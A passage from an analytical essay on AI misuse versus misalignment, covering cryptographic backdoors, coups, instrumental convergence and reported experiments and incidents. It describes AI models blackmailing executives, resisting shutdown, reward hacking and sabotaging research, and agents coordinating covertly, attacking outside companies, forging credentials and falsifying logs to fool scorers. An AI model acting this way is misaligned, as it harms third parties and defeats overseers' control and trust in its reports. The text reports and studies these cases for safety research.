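The many-actors calculation differs for states because N is small and p is large. Suppose ten states could each find a break, and each had an even chance of keeping it for its own use. The probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9 per cent. It is again doubtful that their decisions would be independent, since allies share discoveries and rivals watch each other, but the motive to keep a break is so common among states that the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figures.

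A historical example that supports this is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make secret keys. NIST published it as a standard in 2006 with two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which the NSA had supplied. At each step the generator multiplied both points by a secret number s. It released most of one coordinate of sQ and used a coordinate of sP as the next value of s.

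In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could know a number d for which P = dQ. That person could take one output and try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part until they found sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, from which they could compute every later output. The output would look secure to anyone who did not know d.

In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had worked to put a weakness into the standard. NIST withdrew the method the following year. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had tampered with its firewall software. The intruders had replaced Juniper's value of Q in 2012, which would have let whoever chose the new value decrypt customers' private connections. Because the design allowed one holder of a secret key, it was easy for someone else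 to become that holder.

The second precedent, EternalBlue, was an attack on a flaw in Windows file sharing. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the attack, and the company released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect more than 200,000 computers and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain attributed WannaCry to North Korea.

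A month later, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that began with a tampered update to tax software. It spread around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. Neither North Korea nor Russia had needed to find the flaw. EternalBlue exploited an implementation flaw, which Microsoft had patched before either attack began. If someone stole and published a secret mathematical attack, there might be no patch to install.

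Governments sometimes disclose such discoveries, as the NSA's announcement of December 2026 showed. But AI companies had made those discoveries, so the NSA would not have been the only one to know about them even if it had stayed silent. Until organisations replace the affected algorithms, any government that knows the details could still exploit their weaknesses.

### Seizing power with obedient systems

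Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently capable AI could also let a small group seize power in its own country. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse an order or warn the public. If AI systems could do that work, the leaders would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. A company executive could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design and hacking. A practical break of digital signatures would be especially useful to such a group, because it might let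 them issue military or government orders in someone else's name.

The argument relies on history and on forecasts of future systems, not on any known attempt. AI in 2026 could not replace an army, and a group that took over computer networks would still have to control territory, police and public opinion. Rival groups might also have capable systems. But if the forecasts are right, the harm could be very large and hard to reverse, because a ruler with an obedient automated security force would no longer depend on people who could withdraw their support.

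The usual way to reduce the risk of misuse by many actors is to limit how many people have access to a capability. Keeping it inside one company or ministry makes an attack by an outsider less likely, but it also gives the people inside a larger advantage over everyone else.

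## Why might the systems' own goals be the greater threat?

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, but a system's own goals could lead to harm without one, even if those goals are not sinister. A capable enough system pursuing almost any goal has reasons to gain access and resources and to avoid interference, whether or not its developers wanted it to.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

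*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that a system with harmless goals could still do harm. An advanced system would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and stop others from changing its goals. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the idea into two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A system would therefore not become kind simply because it became more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a system can't keep working towards its goal if someone switches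 it off or rewrites the goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources also help with most goals.

Suppose a system would finish its task 90 per cent of the time if left running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches it off first. Its chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90 per cent, which gives the system an incentive to do so whatever its task is. A designer could remove the incentive with a penalty for disabling the switch that outweighs the nine-point gain, but would then have to anticipate every other way the system could keep itself running.

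Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple version, a system can reach four outcomes, one by shutting down and the other three only by staying on. If its goal ranks the four in random order, there is a three in four chance that the top-ranked outcome requires staying on. If staying on makes a thousand outcomes reachable instead of three, the odds are a thousand to one in favour of staying on. But developers don't draw goals at random, and training may favour the few goals compatible with shutting down. Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as a prediction about trained systems.

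Bostrom also adds qualifications. A system with access to good advice may have little use for more knowledge of its own, and one that faces equally powerful rivals may find that the drawbacks of expanding outweigh the benefits. But even limited goals can be unsafe. A system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as the extra checking had no downside for it.

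### Carlsmith's six premises

These arguments describe an incentive but not how likely a disaster is. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the worry into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they accurately model what they could gain from power over people.

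| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
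| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimates unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He noted that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. A reader who thinks that the first two premises have already come true would get 9.9 per cent by multiplying his other four figures.

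He was least confident about premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, he thought training strongly against visible attempts to gain power might help a great deal. On premise 5, he expected smaller failures to come first and prompt recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors.

Such corrections could fail if AI speeds up its own development, since there may be little time to learn from each failure. Safer methods may also cost more or produce weaker systems, which puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. A system might also behave well for years after release because trying to gain power was not yet worth the risk of detection.

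### The claim that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humanity at almost every mental task, everyone on Earth will die.

Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well, and nobody understands in detail what the numbers represent. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect the model's preferences to be only loosely related to what its developers intended. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugary food was nourishing. People then invented sweeteners that taste sweet but provide almost no energy.

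A superintelligence with preferences that had gone wrong in this way could satisfy them better by using the matter and energy that people need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that it would defeat humanity without claiming to know how, just as a beginner can safely predict losing to a chess champion without knowing the moves. They also think developers would get only one chance, because they can test safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the first failure in a stronger system would be final.

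They differ most from Carlsmith on the one-chance step. He thinks people may contain a series of increasingly serious failures and learn from them. If capability rises gradually, methods that work on one system have a fair chance of working on the next. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because developers constantly inspect their results and try again, and evolution involved no such process.

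Near-certainty is hard to justify for an argument with so many steps. Five independent steps that are each 90 per cent likely have only a 59 per cent chance of all being true. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that many paths lead to the same outcome, so no single step has to happen exactly as they describe. That makes their conclusion less fragile, but it still depends on nobody finding a way to control such a system before someone builds it.

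### Why the results could be worse than misuse

Someone who accepts the whole case for misuse can still expect misaligned systems to do more damage, because human attackers usually have a stake in the world they are attacking. A thief needs stolen bitcoin to keep its value, and a dictator needs people to rule, but a system with an unrelated goal might need neither. Carlsmith notes that such a system could harm people without hating them, if they were competing with it for resources or trying to stop it.

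An AI system pursuing its own goals would also need fewer accomplices than people misusing AI. A group that seizes power with obedient AI must still agree on its aims and trust its members, whereas a system could run thousands of copies of itself that share the same goal. But it would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which would limit what it could do until machines could do those jobs.

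Carlsmith puts most weight on the risk that a system will resist correction, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat such systems separately from accidents for the same reason. A capable system with a conflicting goal might work against the people trying to contain it. When a person misuses AI, the police can arrest the user or the developer can close the account, and the system will not normally try to stop them.

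When a model that follows instructions improves, criminals gain a better tool, but so do defenders. Every improvement to a misaligned model makes it harder to contain, and defenders who use copies of it may be relying on the system they need to guard against.

Copies of a model also change the many-actors calculation, which assumed that each person decides separately. If one copy would break a rule in a given situation, most others probably would too. The risk then depends much less on the number of copies than on whether the model has a tendency to break the rule at all. Removing that tendency fixes every copy at once, but a developer who misses it may have released it to millions of users.

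Misuse is still a serious threat despite these differences. A ruler with an obedient automated army might also be impossible to remove. The argument that misalignment is the greater threat is strongest for the most extreme outcomes, which also have the least direct evidence.

### What a cryptographic break would offer

Most large projects require some mix of access, money and authority, and a practical break of a cryptographic system could supply all three. An AI agent could use them whether its goal was to cure a disease, score well on a test or update ten thousand old devices.

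Breaking cryptography could also help an AI system avoid correction. Operators stop or repair software remotely by sending it authenticated commands and signed updates. A system that could forge these might override the real ones.

Such a system would share a state's reason for keeping the discovery secret, and a criminal's reason for trying easier routes first.

### Experiments on misaligned behaviour

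In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known test, a model managed the email of a fictional company and had an ordinary goal, such as promoting American industry. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

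When Anthropic then removed both the plan to replace the model and the conflict between its goal and the company's, the models almost never blackmailed anyone, so the pressure of the situation caused the behaviour. When researchers told Opus 4 directly not to use personal information as leverage, it still did so in 37 per cent of runs.

The scenario was highly artificial because it gave the model a secret, a deadline and few other options. The figures therefore show what models could do under pressure and don't measure the chance of blackmail in an office. Newer models misbehaved much less. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, found almost no misbehaviour in such scenarios, but the model's responses often included remarks that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed its internal signals of being tested, some misbehaviour returned.

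In another experiment, a model resisted being shut down, apparently because it gave too much weight to its task. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow it. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind stated in the instructions that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems, the models they tested stopped resisting. Giving too much weight to a task is a milder fault than wanting to survive, and it is the same incentive as in the switch calculation.

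Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined where such behaviour might come from. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the intended work, for example by making a program report that its tests have passed. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks and trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to help with the research project's own code, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them.

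The same experiment produced a partial remedy. When the training instructions said that the tricks were acceptable, the model cheated just as often, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. One explanation is that permission lets the model learn the tricks without learning to break rules in general. This is hopeful, but it also suggests that developers can accidentally create harmful tendencies through an ordinary scoring mistake.

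The newest figures come from AISI, the UK government institute that also measured the open-weight gap. In September 2026 it reported on a fully simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, run before its release and with its filters against hacking switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase fits the claim that misalignment becomes more dangerous with capability. However, Sol may have attempted more attacks than it completed, since completing one takes skill as well as inclination.

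### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

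*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the source of these counts. Two of the three work at METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, and the third works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model and about 5 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

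Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. These agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Early reports had instead described a search for solutions to the test. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models had been looking for them in Hugging Face's data, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

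In fact OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

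The instructions allowed only the specified flaw, and the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that an attack on an outside company was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them joined it. They apparently joined because the research would help everyone on the board and they were inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought the attack was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

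Some of the behaviour fits instrumental convergence closely. OpenAI found that certain agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. They also used cryptography. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published signature keys, and they sent 429 signed messages to prove who they were. On 13 July agents also obtained a signing key inside OpenAI's own systems and used it to forge administrators' credentials. This was a smaller version of the forgery in the opening example, but it relied on a stolen key instead of a mathematical attack.

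Several agents, however, deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs early, to gather information for the others. A simple survival drive would have led them to do the opposite. Bostrom had allowed for this, arguing that software which can copy itself has more reason to preserve its goals than to preserve any particular copy. But it is just as possible that the agents were carrying over habits from training, where OpenAI had taught some models to work in teams.

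The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained altered entries, though all the alterations they found were small and easy to spot. Whenever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to deceive the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent saying it wanted to deceive people.

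The most worrying part of the record is that the agents' behavior continued after OpenAI tried to correct it. Agents first left messages for each other in May. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, which erased an earlier message board, and restarted testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were communicating again. After Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, agents concentrated on OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. Nothing suggests that they planned to outlast the repairs. OpenAI had closed particular security holes without changing the agents' tendency to look for new ones.

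Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their main counts are probably sound, because they had the actual messages, but their account of what the agents were trying to do is less certain.

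### Breaches at Anthropic and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype. The tests were supposed to take place in isolated, fictional networks, but a mistake in the set-up had left a route to the internet.

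The models were apparently trying to complete the exercise. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. Paganini adds that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic says the models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring it uses for public versions.

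Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but that count includes properly isolated tests, in which the model had no chance to enter a real company's network. The rate would be higher among only the runs where the model had the opportunity. The earliest breach happened in April, and Anthropic discovered it only in July, so the company's ordinary checks had missed it.

AISI also published an incident report, covering 122 runs, on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own hacking tests. By the end of the summer, two leading developers and a government tester had reported agents going beyond what their testers had authorised.

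In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Delaying a leading product is expensive, so the decision is better evidence of a real problem than a general statement of concern. The decision doesn't show that the model had a dangerous aim, since a model can exceed its authority just by doing more than its user asked. The report also doesn't establish how much harm the model might have done.

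### Assigned tasks, faulty tests and role-play

None of the agents in these incidents began with a goal of its own. People had told them to hack something, and they hacked more than they were asked to. A critic could reasonably attribute this to badly specified assignments, especially since the testers had switched off safeguards and some of the tasks had no solution.

Those who fear misalignment reply that they predicted this failure. Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that a harmless goal could lead a system to harmful means, and neither argument depends on the system inventing the goal. In the Hugging Face case, the goal had also shifted. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, and that difference led them to attack a company unconnected to the test. OpenAI described the result as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

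The reply is convincing about the first part of the argument, that capable systems will sometimes choose means nobody wanted, but it gives much less support to the later parts. The agents' aims concerned a test that was going to end, and activity fell sharply when a large batch of runs stopped on 12 July. The damage was far less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Nobody has shown that these systems have lasting goals that they would pursue across tasks and conceal from people for years.

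Better isolation in the faulty set-ups would have prevented both companies' breaches, and public versions of the models have safeguards that the test versions lacked. But isolation would not remove the tendency that led to the breaches, and agents can be given impossible tasks in ordinary work too. For example, an employee may ask an agent to finish a job by Friday when the only person who can approve it is on holiday.

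Another doubt about the experiments is that the model might have been acting out a story. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a lot of fiction about machines that turn on their makers, and an executive with a secret affair is an obvious plot device. Anthropic tried to test this by looking at what Opus 4 wrote about its situation. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. If it was only playing along with a test, it should have resorted to blackmail more often when it wrote that it was in one. However, what a model writes about its situation does not reliably show what determines its behaviour.

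Role-play can also harm victims. Anthropic's three models breached the systems of real companies that they apparently took for part of an exercise. An agent could likewise forge a real software update because it thinks it is in a simulation.

### The sceptics of machine drives

Some critics reject the theory itself. In their 2019 essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the will to dominate. Humans and other social animals compete for status because evolution rewarded it, they wrote, but an AI system has no such history and would want power only if someone built that desire into it. LeCun has also argued that designers can give future systems firm limits along with their goals, and that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

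Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objects in particular to the idea that a machine's goal will always justify its means. People often pursue goals within limits. A chess player who wants to win does not normally poison the opponent, and a designer could try to give a machine similar limits.

Bostrom would partly agree with the objection about evolution. He thinks "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge that a system feels and has to resist. Most people file tax returns without any drive to do so, because failing to would interfere with other things they want. His argument applies to any system that plans well enough to notice what would help it reach its goals. That weakens the objection, since a machine with no interest in status might still acquire access because a task required it.

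The objection about limits is stronger, because instrumental reasons lead to harm only if nothing in the system outweighs them, and most AI agents complete most tasks without attacking anyone. But the July agents had limits in their instructions and training, and they often recognised that they were exceeding them.

The incident also weakens the claim that someone must build in such tendencies on purpose. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files, network settings and scoring code became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, because the training had rewarded them. No one at OpenAI had intended to create an agent that looked for access it should not have. LeCun could fairly answer that this was an engineering fault, which developers can correct with further training. But they would have to notice the fault before the system became able to hide it.

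## Can the two threats be told apart?

The two threats can often be told apart. A gang that extorts a hospital is a different problem from an AI agent that attacks a company nobody told it to attack. But other cases involve some of each, and some writers think sorting them distracts from the more basic danger of how much power AI could give to anyone or anything that uses it.

### Three tests

To classify a case, it helps to ask who set the goal, who chose the means, and who would endorse the result if they knew how it came about. In misuse, a person sets a harmful goal and would endorse the result, even if an AI system worked out every step. In misalignment, the system pursues a goal or uses means that neither its developers nor its users would endorse.

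| Case | Who set the goal? | Who chose the means? | Who would endorse the result? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cipher research of July 2026 | Anthropic's researchers | Mostly the model | The researchers, and anyone who might have relied on HAWK | Neither |
| A criminal buys an attack | The criminal | The seller or the seller's model | The criminal and the seller | Misuse |
| A state keeps a break secret to read messages | The state | Officials, perhaps with a model's help | The state, but not the people it spies on | Misuse, though the state would dispute it |
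| An agent breaks a signature to finish its assigned task | Its employer | The agent | Nobody | Misalignment |
| A system pursues a lasting goal of its own | The system, as a result of its training | The system | No person | Misalignment |

A system that chooses its own means is not necessarily misaligned. Mythos chose almost all the mathematics in the cipher research, while the researcher mainly set targets and prompted it to keep working. The forging agent had similar freedom, but its employer would have rejected what it did.

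The state is the hardest case to classify. An intelligence agency that reads a rival's messages intends to harm the rival, but it would probably call its work defence. Two people could answer all three questions the same way and still disagree about whether this is misuse. They would be disagreeing about espionage, and learning more about the AI system would not settle that.

Endorsement can also change. Suppose the company finds out that its agent forged a signature, is pleased that the devices work, and gives the agent the same job next month, and the agent forges another. The agent behaved identically both times, but the first forgery was misalignment and the second is closer to misuse, or at least to negligence. A manager who deliberately never asks how the agent meets its deadlines is somewhere between misalignment and misuse.

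### Stolen, power-seeking and secretly loyal models

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that thieves who copy a model's parameters are in the same position as its designers. The thieves can retrain the model to follow their goals, using the same methods that made it follow its developer's. This is misuse even though the model is acting against its developer's intentions, because the thieves set the goal and would endorse the result.

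A model that resisted retraining by thieves would be safer in their hands, but the same resistance would alarm a developer trying to correct a fault.

A model that someone orders to seek power is harder to judge. Suppose a minister tells a system to take control of the country's communications. The system gathers access and prevents others from shutting it down, as a misaligned system might, but the minister wants it to. The difference may appear only when the minister tells it to stop. If the system obeys, the case was misuse throughout, but if it resists the order, it has become misaligned as well.

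Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system statically aligned if its goals match its owner's now but do not follow later changes, and dynamically aligned if its goals change with the owner's wishes. A dynamically aligned system would obey the minister's order to stop, but it would also be a better tool for the next minister with a bad plan.

A third mixed case is a model that someone has trained to advance one party's interests without the model's operators, auditors or users knowing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, says that researchers can already train simple versions of this into open-weight models, and that these versions escape audits that examine only a model's answers. It also mentions a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some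 politically sensitive questions.

A secretly loyal model is well aligned with its principal but has an agenda hidden from everyone else, and finding that agenda is much like finding a misaligned goal. The person who planted the loyalty is misusing the system, but an auditor may be unable to identify them.

Sometimes it is unclear whether anyone planted the loyalty. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. Several developers have published rules against such favouritism. OpenAI's, for instance, forbid an assistant to steer users by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". The model's answers could be the same whether the company trained it to protect the company's reputation, which would be a mild form of secret loyalty, or it picked up the habit from its training without anyone wanting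 it, which would be misalignment.

### Harmful training that spreads

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a quick way to make money.

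*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study, by Betley and co-authors, found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions. But Betley and co-authors had picked those questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is the fairer estimate.

The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the person or model that wrote them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. Similarly, Anthropic found that a model given permission to cheat in training was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

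Misuse can therefore produce a misaligned system through emergent misalignment. A gang might fine-tune an open-weight model to hide flaws in software and find that the model also deceives the gang, which nobody asked it to do.

OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, or features. A feature they called a "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave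 better. Further training on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that a misaligned model may be playing a character it learned from human writing.

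Later attempts to reproduce the effect gave mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They asked both copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the other described hunting the person down with a gun. But only two of the 12 models were misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

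The misalignment also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early, with the model still having learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task. They conclude that developers can prevent the problem with careful training. That would reassure only a company that knows to test its model during training. Developers of smaller models can't assume their models are safe either, since the paper cites a 32-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time after medical fine-tuning.

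Other recent rates range widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27 to 35 per cent after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports material. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, reports 5.9 per cent after training on unusual tastes in art and 4.5 per cent after training on toilet humour, with nothing malicious in the data. Misalignment of this kind may therefore not need a malicious trainer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that the effect is sensitive to minor details such as the length of the training answers.

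The rates are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the score that counts as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate often behaved badly in different ways. Misalignment does spread from narrow training, but no single percentage describes how common or dangerous the spread is.

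### Nielsen's argument about power

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the debate gives too much weight to who is in control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he considers artificial superintelligence (ASI) that can also act in the physical world. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power such systems would confer, whether people or uncontrolled machines used it.

Nielsen starts from the claim that a deep understanding of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and computing, and also to nuclear weapons. A system that is very good at discovering useful truths will therefore discover dangerous ones too. Some might amount to what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill most of humanity. This is the danger Bostrom describes in his vulnerable world hypothesis, and AI would speed up the search for such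 technologies.

Nielsen thinks aligning one system does not remove that danger, because armies, criminals and rival companies will build others with fewer restrictions. Alignment may even bring the danger closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to produce answers people prefer. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, and that success helped to start an expensive race to build more powerful systems. Companies will pay for this kind of safety because it sells, but they have less reason to pay for protection against dangerous knowledge in general.

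Nielsen also thinks the focus on rogue machines misleads sceptics, who find the idea implausible and then dismiss the whole risk. He does not rule out loss of control. In a postscript, he compares alignment to arm strength for a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. The swimmer probably needs it, but training only arm strength would eventually do more harm than good.

Cryptography supports the central part of his argument. Once someone had published a practical method for forging a common type of digital signature, attackers would not need AI to use it. Even if the developer deleted the model that found the method and the police arrested whoever had asked for it, every device that accepted those signatures would still be exposed.

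The damage from a cryptographic break can still depend heavily on who finds it and whether they report it or hide it. Unlike a recipe for a deadly virus, a break loses most of its power once people replace the algorithm, except against messages that someone has already recorded. Publishing the attack on HAWK probably prevented harm, because the designers withdrew the scheme before anyone relied on it. If a spy agency or a secretive AI agent had found the same weakness after millions of devices had adopted HAWK, it could have exploited the flaw for years.

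An uncontrolled system might not need dangerous new knowledge either. OpenAI's agents forged administrators' credentials with a stolen key, not a mathematical discovery. If AI systems ran most power stations and deliveries, they could do great harm just by refusing to work.

### Catastrophe without an AI agent

Nielsen's argument also applies to systems with no goals. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that plan for themselves, but people could do the planning and use the system only for the technical work. A government might ask a model for one attack after another, and decide for itself which to use, when to strike and how to avoid detection.

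Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, is a precedent that did not involve AI. It carried valid signatures that its makers had produced with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. The program had no motivation of its own, and its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, had planned the operation for years. A more capable tool could let people like them attack many more targets.

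People and the AI system they direct still form an agent, since together they can plan, act and seek power. But they could cause a disaster sooner than an AI acting on its own, because theirs does not require AI that plans well without them. Such a disaster may also be easier to detect and harder to expand, because the people directing it have to communicate and can supervise only so many systems at once.

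People can also misjudge the power of a technology they fully control. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test whose designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation, although the bomb had no goals and nobody had meant to harm them.

### Competition as a common cause

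Structural accounts of AI risk concern causes that misuse and misalignment share, and competition is the most obvious. Suppose two companies can each spend three months testing whether a new model helps criminals and whether it exceeds its instructions. If only one tests, it loses $2 billion in sales to the other, but if both test, neither loses anything.

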